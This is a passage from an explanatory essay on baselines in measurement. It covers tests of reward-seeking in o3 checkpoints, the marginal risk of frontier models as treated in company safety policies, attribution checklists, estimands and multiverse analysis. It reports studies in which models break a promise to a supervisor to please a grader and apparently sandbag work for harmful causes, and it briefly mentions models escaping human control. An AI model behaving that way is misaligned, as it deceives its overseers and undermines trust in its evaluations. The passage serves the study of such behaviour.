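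Telling the model in its prompt what the grader likes is unreliable, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. Researchers instead trained the model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents describing the grader's preferences. If the documents describe a grader that rewards a compact style of Python code and the model starts using that style, it may be doing so because the grader rewards it or because it inferred that users like it too. The documents may also have made the style more likely simply by mentioning it.

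The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), shows that this problem undermined an early version of the test. Højmark and colleagues had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law required the compact style. The model reasoned that the leadership must support European law, so it adopted the style. Models trained to please different authorities reacted in much the same way whichever authority the documents described, so the test couldn't identify which authority each model had been trained to please.

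Their solution is to train two copies of the model on opposite beliefs. In one, the grader prefers style A and the developers prefer style B. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The result is

gap = rate of A when the grader prefers A − rate of A when the developers prefer A

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can't finish its task without that tool.

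| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Comparing with the untouched model would have been misleading here. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its original level, so documents in which the grader rewards finishing at any cost would have seemed to make the model more honest. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets made honesty more prominent, because both discuss it at length. Subtracting one condition from the other cancels this shared effect.

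A simple model shows what the subtraction removes and what it leaves mixed together. Let b be the rate of broken promises after the shared effect of the documents, g the influence of the grader's preference and l the influence of the leadership's. If these simply add up, the two rates are b + g − l and b − g + l, so

gap = 2(g − l)

The gap no longer contains the shared part b, but a gap of zero could mean either that neither party affects the model's behaviour or that both affect it equally. Højmark and colleagues accept that their measure is relative. They reduce the ambiguity by testing several pairs and including a fictional European law that they expected to matter little. For coding style, the gaps grew during training in the pairs that included the grader and changed comparatively little in the others. This suggests that the change was specific to the grader, although the result comes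 from a single training run.

Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose loyalties they knew. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whether each model had learned to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly ranked the grader slightly above users for the model trained to please users. They attribute this error to that model's weak training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader. The two sets of documents could also differ in how believable they are, which would bias the gap at any one point in training.

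### When the neutral prompt is missing a sentence

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used both opposed and neutral conditions to test whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. Seven models wrote essays, grant summaries, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other language models then judged pairs of entries without seeing this promise.

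In the opposed conditions, the prompts differed only in whether the sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Excluding ties, the entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of comparisons (uncertainty range 48.7% to 53.6%). The judges could detect better work when it existed. When the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled", a difference of only a word or so, its entries won 61.2% of the time.

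For harmful outcomes, Zhou and Ackerman used a neutral baseline, a competition prompt with no promised outcome. Entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons, and only 29.9% when the entries were grant summaries. They say this looks like sandbagging, meaning deliberately poor work.

But the neutral prompt had no sponsor, funding or outcome, so the edit added a whole sentence as well as the harm. Highly ranked outcomes in the same kind of sentence didn't improve on the empty prompt, but that doesn't show whether the sentence itself makes the writing worse. Comparing a harmful cause with a harmless one, with the same sponsor in both prompts, would separate the effect of the harm from that of the extra sentence. Zhou and Ackerman also removed refusals before the judging, so the result covers only the cases where the model agreed to write. This probably makes the effect look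 smaller, since a refusal would have lost to almost any essay.

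## Which world should a new model's risk be compared with?

Before releasing a model, an AI company has to judge whether it could help someone cause a disaster, such as a biological attack or the collapse of a power grid. Such events are too rare for anyone to estimate their total probability well. It is easier to estimate how much a new model adds, which is its marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the new model − risk in the baseline world

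Some of the evidence comes from uplift studies, in which researchers give two groups of people the same task, such as planning laboratory work, but let only one group use the model. The uplift is the difference between the groups' success rates. As in a drug trial, the researchers have to decide what the other group gets instead, which could be a search engine, an older model or a rival company's model. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list several such baselines and think the right one may depend on the purpose.

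Marginal risk can also be expressed as a ratio, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using a difference, because a 5% rise adds many more deaths when the cause is common, like heart attacks, than when it is rare, like shark attacks.

### Five models that each add two points

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking into a company's network without AI. Companies A and B then take turns releasing models, starting in 2023, and each model raises that chance by 2 percentage points.

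| Model | Released by | Attacker's chance | Added to the previous model | Added to a world without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 7% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2 | B | 9% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 3 | A | 11% | 2 points | 6 points |
| 4 | B | 13% | 2 points | 8 points |
| 5 | A | 15% | 2 points | 10 points |

The marginal risk of model 5 is 10 points compared with no AI, 8 compared with the best technology of 2023, 4 compared with company A's last model and 2 compared with its rival's best. If each company introduces safeguards only when a model adds at least 5 points to the risk from what is already available, neither will ever introduce any. With no AI as the baseline, they would have to introduce them starting with model 3. A company can also make its marginal risk look smaller by releasing models more often, since ten models that each add 1 point still lead to the same 15%.

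The small steps are also harder to measure. An uplift study needs about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 15% and 5% at the usual significance level. It needs about 4,700 in each group to detect the difference between 15% and 13%. A study of ordinary size that compares each model with the previous one will therefore usually find no significant uplift, even if total uplift keeps rising.

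Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently specify which type they used. They warn that with post-AI baselines, each model may look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

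Even a 2023 baseline must specify whether it includes AI, because people could already use chatbots that year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. A footnote defines the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. In the example, that baseline includes model 1, so model 5 appears 2 points safer than it would if compared with a world without AI.

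### The case for a post-AI baseline

If company A withholds model 5, attackers can still use model 4, so their chance of success falls from 15% to 13%. Company A can't remove the other 8 points by itself, because company B's model is already available. A post-AI baseline measures the effect of company A's decision, which company A needs to know when deciding whether to release model 5.

Anthropic argues more broadly that if one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry group, adds that a fixed historical standard ignores changes in the world that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose new hacking tools raise an attacker's chance of success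 without AI from 5% to 8%. Comparing today with 2023 would wrongly attribute those 3 percentage points to AI, much as a starting-state baseline penalises an agent for what other people do. The pre-AI baseline should be today's world without AI, but that becomes harder to estimate each year as AI changes what people know and what they can find online.

This case is strongest when attackers would switch to the rival's model. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may not know about that model or may find it hard to use. If they know only company A's products, withholding model 5 leaves them with model 3, and their chance falls to 11%. Attackers may also do more harm with two models than with either one alone. Defenders of the post-AI baseline can rightly reply that these are mistakes in predicting what attackers would do, not faults in the baseline. But a company that wants to release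 a model has a reason to assume that attackers could easily switch.

For accidents, the risk a new model adds may not be small. If a chatbot gives harmful medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault will harm more people, because more people will use one or the other. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about loss of control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%, so the second model adds almost as much risk as the first.

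### The case for a fixed baseline

The second model's contribution shrinks as the first becomes more dangerous. With independent risks,

added risk = own risk × (1 − rival's risk)

A model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe adds 0.99 percentage points to the total risk if the rival's chance is 1%, but only 0.5 points if the rival's chance is 50%. The model looks about half as risky in the second case because the rival is reckless, even though the company has done nothing to make its model safer. Comparing with a world without AI gives 1 point in both cases.

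Two companies can also each point to the other's model to excuse their own. If both release models that raise the attacker's chance from 5% to 15%, and attackers gain nothing from having both, each model has zero marginal risk compared with the other, even though together they add 10 percentage points. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some places would hold every owner liable.

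*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that the problem could get worse if the baseline includes models that companies expect from competitors as well as existing ones. Each company might then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

Other industries use relative standards, but usually to stop safety from getting worse. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

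The case for a fixed baseline is convincing for anyone responsible for the total risk, such as a government. The baseline is less useful to company A, which still has to choose between 13% and 15%. It could show that 15% is unacceptable, but company A couldn't bring the risk down to 5% by itself.

### When a company may lower its safeguards

Some companies have written the post-AI argument into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

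These conditions prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but they don't set a minimum standard. If the rival weakens its safeguards again, OpenAI may do the same, as long as its own remain slightly stronger and it judges that each step adds little risk. The conditions are also hard to check. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hadn't determined whether the model definitely needed stronger protections. Judging a rival's model is harder, because a company has less access to it and its safeguards may be secret.

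OpenAI's wording may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still used the existing framework to classify Astra as the company's first model with a critical level of cybersecurity capability. Once a model like Astra is available, it becomes part of every other developer's post-AI baseline.

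Williams and colleagues collected the wording of four other companies' policies, all from 2025.

| Company | What it compares a model with | How the comparison matters |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Public models with weaker security | It may adjust its recommended security level if its model's capabilities aren't meaningfully different |
| Meta | A world without "this particular model" | A model is critical only if the threat would not occur without it |
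| Microsoft | Available tools, including models anyone can download | It considers the extra capability the model provides |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | It looks for a material increase over these |

Meta's test is the most vulnerable to the asbestos problem. If either of two models would be enough for an attack, the attack could still occur without one of them, so neither counts as critical. Amazon's baseline is the least clear, because "existing tools" may or may not include other companies' models.

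### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's position has changed most. In 2023 it allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. By May 2025 it said it might lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent measures. It reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic could therefore act on a forecast about a rival, whereas OpenAI requires confirmation.

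The July 2026 policy no longer contains that clause. However, Anthropic also no longer promises to meet the full safety standard whatever others do. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, the research group where Williams and colleagues work, says it is better to be honest about such limits than to retain promises a company won't keep. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

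Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it is clearly ahead of every competitor, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with similar models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if the race is close and one competitor is careless, which is when a post-AI baseline is most tempting. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but doesn't promise to.

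These promises concern models that pass a threshold for automating AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model probably hadn't met it. Whether Anthropic now has to delay anything depends on how soon it expects a model that does and on what its competitors are doing.

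The threshold also depends on a baseline, since one way to meet it is for AI progress to become twice as fast, mainly because of automation. Anthropic compares the current rate with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it observed before AI helped much. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if models normally improve ninefold a year, they would improve 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled rate.

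Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI, but AI keeps it at ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been, because two years of threefold progress multiply to ninefold, but it is no faster than before. Anthropic would not count this as meeting the threshold, since the existing trend could continue. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration. Someone asking how much AI already contributes to AI research should use the threefold rate as the baseline instead.

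### Does anyone report both baselines?

None of these provisions requires a company to publish a model's risk against both a pre-AI and a post-AI baseline. Anthropic comes closest. In the risk reports it publishes every three to six months, it has to assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It must also say when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

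If Anthropic thinks the industry's total risk is high and relies partly on a marginal argument to go ahead, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must approve the report as well as the chief executive.

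Absolute risk differs slightly from risk compared with a pre-AI world. Model 5's absolute risk is 15%, which includes the 5% chance of success that attackers would have had without AI. A reader who sees only the 15% and the 2-point increase over the risk with the rival's model can't work out that AI has added 10 points.

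## How to report sensitivity to the baseline

The easiest way to handle disagreements about baselines is to publish the outcome in every condition, so that readers can subtract whichever baseline they need. A company can report an attacker's chance of success without AI, with a rival's model, and with its own model. An attribution study can report f(x) and f(x′), and an ablation study can report the model's loss before and after each replacement. This only helps with baselines that someone has tried, and readers also need to know exactly what each baseline was.

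### A checklist for attribution

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed ten things that every attribution study should report. The table lists them with the sample entries they wrote for integrated gradients on ResNet-50.

| Item | What to report | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The model and the output to explain | ResNet-50, score for the predicted class |
| R2 | What counts as a feature | Pixels |
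| R3 | The baseline or baseline distribution | A blurred copy of the image |
| R4 | What it means for a feature to be absent | It takes its value from the blurred copy |
| R5 | The path, or the order for adding features | A straight line in 200 steps |
| R6 | Which axioms the method satisfies | Completeness and five others |
| R7 | Approximation error and randomness | Error below 1% |
| R8 | Whether explanations change when the model's weights are random | They do |
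| R9 | Tests of accuracy and stability | Insertion score of 0.74, among others |
| R10 | Known weaknesses in this setting | Flat gradients, unrealistic images along the path |

R3, R4 and R5 define the comparison. For a baseline distribution, R3 includes where the samples come from and how many there are. R4 matters because marginal and conditional Shapley values can differ even when they are computed from the same patients. R5 covers the route from the baseline to the input, which can change how credit is divided. R10 is the place to warn readers about what can go wrong. In a second example, for a credit model, the warning is that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so marginal Shapley values will understate their joint effect.

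Sarpong and Commey think different baselines answer different questions, so an attribution's dependence on its baseline is a fault only if the researcher doesn't name the baseline or presents the result as canonical. That is fair, but a study can complete all ten items with a single baseline. The ResNet-50 sample doesn't list baseline sensitivity as a weakness, although Sarpong and Commey's table of failures includes it for integrated gradients. Readers learn that the baseline was a blurred image, but not whether an average image would have changed the result. An eleventh item could require either the result under another defensible baseline or a reason why no other baseline fits the question.

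Sarpong and Commey offer the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard, and they leave out research on networks' internal components. The next table lists suggested additions for three other kinds of measurement.

| Measurement | The baseline | Other choices that affect the result | A check to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation and patching | The replacement value and the prompts it came from | Which parts to replace, at which word positions, and whether to break or restore the behaviour | Damage from random changes of the same size |
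| Impact penalty | The baseline state or policy, and when it starts | The measure of deviation, whether gains count, the length of rollouts, the weight β | Behaviour in tests for interference and offsetting |
| Behavioural test | The exact wording of the control condition | How much text the edit changes, how many answers to sample, whether the measure shows direction | Results with a control edit and with repeated sampling |

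For an impact penalty, researchers should name both the baseline they used to train the agent and the one they used to score it. If both change at once, readers can't tell whether a difference in the results comes from the agent's behavior or from the scoring.

### Stating the comparison in advance

An estimand is a precise description of the effect a study is meant to measure. The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) recommends that drug companies define one before they design a trial. The estimand specifies the treatment and the alternative, the patients, the outcome for each patient, and how to summarise the outcomes of each group. The FDA warns against letting the data or the method of analysis determine the estimand, which is what happens when a researcher accepts a program's default baseline.

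An estimand also covers events after treatment starts that affect what the outcome means. For example, some patients on a placebo may take a painkiller. The company can count their outcomes anyway, or estimate how they would have done if no painkiller had been available. Ablation involves the same choice when a backup component takes over from the one the researcher has removed. "The effect of removing the component" could mean how well the model does without it, measured by letting the backup respond, or what the component was contributing, measured by holding the backup at its normal value.

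The FDA uses the term "sensitivity analysis" for checks that keep the estimand fixed and vary the assumptions behind the estimate, preferably one at a time. Calculating a mean activation from 2,000 prompts instead of 200 is such a check, but replacing the mean with zero changes the alternative and therefore the estimand. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeated its experiments with averages as a robustness check, and so measured a second effect. The check was still worthwhile because it showed that the main conclusion was true of both effects. If the results had differed, that would not have meant that either was wrong.

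The FDA also mentions tipping-point analysis, which finds how far an assumption would have to change before the conclusion did. Researchers could do the same with a baseline. The earlier loan model gave 2 points per unit of income and 3 per year in the job, and the applicant had 5 units and 2 years. If the baseline applicant has no years in the job and an income of b, the credits are

income: 2 × (5 − b)  job: 3 × 2 = 6

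Income and the job rank equally when the baseline income b is 2. Income ranks first if b is lower, and the job ranks first if it is higher. Readers who think a typical applicant has an income of about 4 can see that the job ranks first, even if they disagree about the exact figure.

The framework is still developing. *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, 2025) lists topics in the guidance that need clarification.

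### Running every defensible analysis

Stating one comparison in advance stops a researcher from choosing it after seeing the results, but doesn't show whether another reasonable comparison would have given a different answer. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) proposes running all the reasonable analyses and reporting every result.

Their example was a study of 275 women, which had found that fertility affected religiosity in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The original researchers had to decide which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile, whether a woman who is dating counts as single, and whom to exclude. Steegen and colleagues combined the reasonable options, many of them taken from the same researchers' other papers. After removing 60 inconsistent combinations from the 180 this produced, they found a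 statistically significant result in only 7 of the remaining 120.

"Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis" suggests reducing the number of options through better theory or measurement. A clearer question about relationship status, for example, would have cut its 120 analyses to 40. AI researchers can sometimes remove options too. Jain and colleagues used a vision transformer that could leave patches out, so they no longer had to choose a colour for missing pixels.

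Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, added a way to display and test the results. They plot the estimates from lowest to highest and mark under each one the choices that produced it. Readers can then see whether, for example, all the high estimates come from the same choice.

They tried this on a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. Of 1,728 reasonable analyses, 1,704 gave an effect in the predicted direction, but only 37 were statistically significant. To find out what chance would produce, they shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times and repeated all the analyses each time. In 425 of the shuffled datasets, at least 37 results were significant, so chance could easily have produced the 37 in the real data.

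A specification curve for an ablation might combine four replacement values, three sets of reference prompts and two measures of damage. One of the replacement values, zero, doesn't depend on the reference prompts, so there are 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 distinct baselines and 20 results. Random changes of the same size could serve the same purpose as the shuffled names. In a behavioural test, the curve could include several wordings of the edit and several control edits. A curve is harder to produce for impact penalties, because each baseline requires training another agent. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to these methods, includes the option of running a sample of the combinations when there are too many to run them all.

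Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran a multiverse analysis of the GPT-2 circuit for choosing between two names, varying seven choices that included the replacement value and the measure of performance. A program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, describing roughly which layers produce the behaviour and how many components take part. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two of these circuits picked at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the circuits, located the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the next most common, from 28%, in late layers.

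Using the same ablation method throughout reduced the disagreement only to 70%, using the same performance measure reduced it to 59%, and comparing only circuits of equal size reduced it to 27%. The baseline still had an indirect effect, because the ablation method and the source of the corrupted prompts together accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size.

Size also distorted the comparison with random circuits. Among circuits of equal size, the random ones disagreed 42% of the time and the real ones 27%. Without matching for size, the random circuits seemed more consistent than the real ones, with 68% disagreement, but only because large random circuits include every component and so always lead to the same statement.

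Mahale recommends that anyone filing such a statement list the defensible analyses, cite a source for each, and report the share that supports the statement. A regulator could then require a minimum share, such as 80%.

### A worked report

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher wants to know how much a language model relies on what attention head A detects in the current prompt when it chooses between two names. Before running any tests, the researcher writes down the estimand:

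- Comparison: head A's normal output against its output on another prompt of the same kind, picked at random
- Prompts: 1,000 new sentences like the one about Ann and Ben
- Outcome: the model's loss, which rises as the right name becomes less probable
- Summary: the average increase in loss
- Other components: free to respond, so the result includes the help of any backup

Resampling suits this question because it removes only the information about the current prompt. The researcher also plans to report the results with zero, the mean and the optimal constant as baselines. The search for an optimal constant needs a stopping rule. The rule in the benchmark *MIB* (2025) allows up to 1,000 steps and ends the search early if the loss on separate prompts stops improving.

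The table gives the increase in loss for head A and two others.

| Head | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

The optimal constant does the least damage in every row, as it should. If it had done clearly more damage than the mean, the search would probably have gone wrong.

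Head A's effect ranges from 0.20 to 0.90 and is always positive, but it ranks first with zeros and second with the other baselines. Head C is always third, but the sign of its effect changes. Mechanistic Validity's *Woodward Interventionism*, an online guide to testing claims about circuits, describes a score that measures how much a component's rank varies between ablation methods. Here the variance in rank is 0.19 for head A and 0 for head C, so the score doesn't reflect head C's change of sign. The researcher should therefore report signs as well as ranks. The guide also points out that the score can't show which method is right.

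Next, the researcher compares the damage with that from random changes of the same size, as Kousar and Zia did.

| Baseline | Typical size of change | Increase in loss | Increase from random changes | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 12.0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Resample | 4.2 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Optimal | 3.3 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Head A's output has a large constant part, so setting it to zero moves it four times as far as setting it to its mean. Random changes of that size do nearly as much damage as zeroing. Changing head B does more damage than random changes of the same size, by 0.35, 0.31, 0.35 and 0.23, all higher than head A's excesses. So head A probably ranked first under zeroing because the change was so large. With resampling, the two heads differ by only 0.03. If the margin of uncertainty on that difference is 0.04, the researcher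 can't be sure which head matters more.

Random changes can be unusually harmful, as they were in the first layer of DeiT-Small, so a second control would help. Mechanistic Validity suggests adding noise at several strengths, from half to four times the component's normal variation, and checking whether the damage rises smoothly.

The main result is the 0.42 from resampling, because the researcher chose that comparison in advance. The results as a whole justify this sentence:

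> Head A helps the model choose the right name under all four baselines, with an effect of 0.20 to 0.90, but the results do not show that it matters more than head B.

A researcher who had used only zeros could have written that head A was the most important of the three.

### What a range can't show

The four numbers measure different effects, so the range from 0.20 to 0.90 is not a margin of error around 0.42. The range also depends on which baselines the researcher includes. Without the zero baseline, it would be 0.20 to 0.42. Simonsohn and colleagues accept that only an expert can decide which analyses are reasonable, and that experts will disagree.

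Adding baselines can't narrow a range, but it can lower some measures of disagreement. Mahale concludes that the 73% is a lower bound because the analysis did not include optimal ablation, but this doesn't follow. If two analyses give different statements, 100% of pairs disagree. Adding a third analysis that agrees with one of them reduces this to two pairs out of three.

Averaging the effects across baselines is even riskier. The four effects of head A average 0.455, but that number is not the answer to any question about head A. If the researcher added another baseline that did as much damage as the zero baseline, the average would rise to 0.544, even though the model had not changed. An average over a baseline distribution is different because the probabilities describe a real population, such as the patients in a hospital.

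Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, showed how misleading pooling analyses can be. They simulated 300 people in whom inflammation increased depression, with a true effect of 0.20. They then ran 1,216 analyses with different combinations of inflammation measures, rules for excluding outliers and adjustment variables. The median estimate was 0.01, partly because half the analyses adjusted for fatigue. In the simulation, both inflammation and depression caused fatigue, and adjusting for a shared consequence distorts the relationship between its causes. When Del Giudice and Gangestad kept only the choices they could justify, 12 analyses remained. They divided these into two groups of six, because researchers who didn't know the true causes might reasonably hold either of two theories about fatigue.

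Researchers should combine results from different baselines only when they have good reason to expect the same answer from each. Two random samples of reference prompts meet this standard, but a zero baseline and a mean baseline usually don't. If one baseline is clearly better for the question, researchers should use it. If they can't tell which is better, they should report the results separately.

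By this standard, some of the disagreement that Mahale found isn't a sign of unreliability. One performance measure tested whether a circuit is enough by itself and another tested whether the model needs it, and the right circuit for one purpose may be wrong for the other. This can't explain all of the disagreement, since 59% of it remained when the measure was the same.

Agreement between baselines can also mislead. In the worked example, the mean, the resampled outputs and the optimal constant all came from prompts that call for a name, so all three may preserve whatever those prompts share, as averages did with the Python feature. If so, three similar results would provide little more evidence than one. A mean over ordinary text would be a better addition than a fourth baseline from the same prompts.

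### When one baseline is better

Steegen and colleagues say that when one option is clearly the most appropriate, variation across the others is uninformative. The decision a reader faces can determine which baseline is appropriate. An engineer who is about to delete an attention head needs the result with the head's output set to zero. A psoriasis patient who would otherwise take etanercept needs the comparison with etanercept, not the larger advantage over placebo.

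Reporting extra baselines can also make a good analysis harder to find. If a study involves five choices with two options each, and only one option is right for each choice, then only 1 of the 32 combinations is correct. A researcher who reports all 32 equally may look more thorough but be less informative than one who reports just the correct combination.

People may find good arguments for whichever baseline suits them. This is harder if they have to make the argument before seeing the results, to someone who doesn't share their interests. In drug trials, the FDA expects the company and the regulator to discuss the estimand in advance. Chen's insurance contracts for AI agents fix the default action beforehand for a similar reason. An AI company could agree with an outside evaluator on the baseline for a risk assessment before testing begins, and still publish the outcome in every condition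 it tests.
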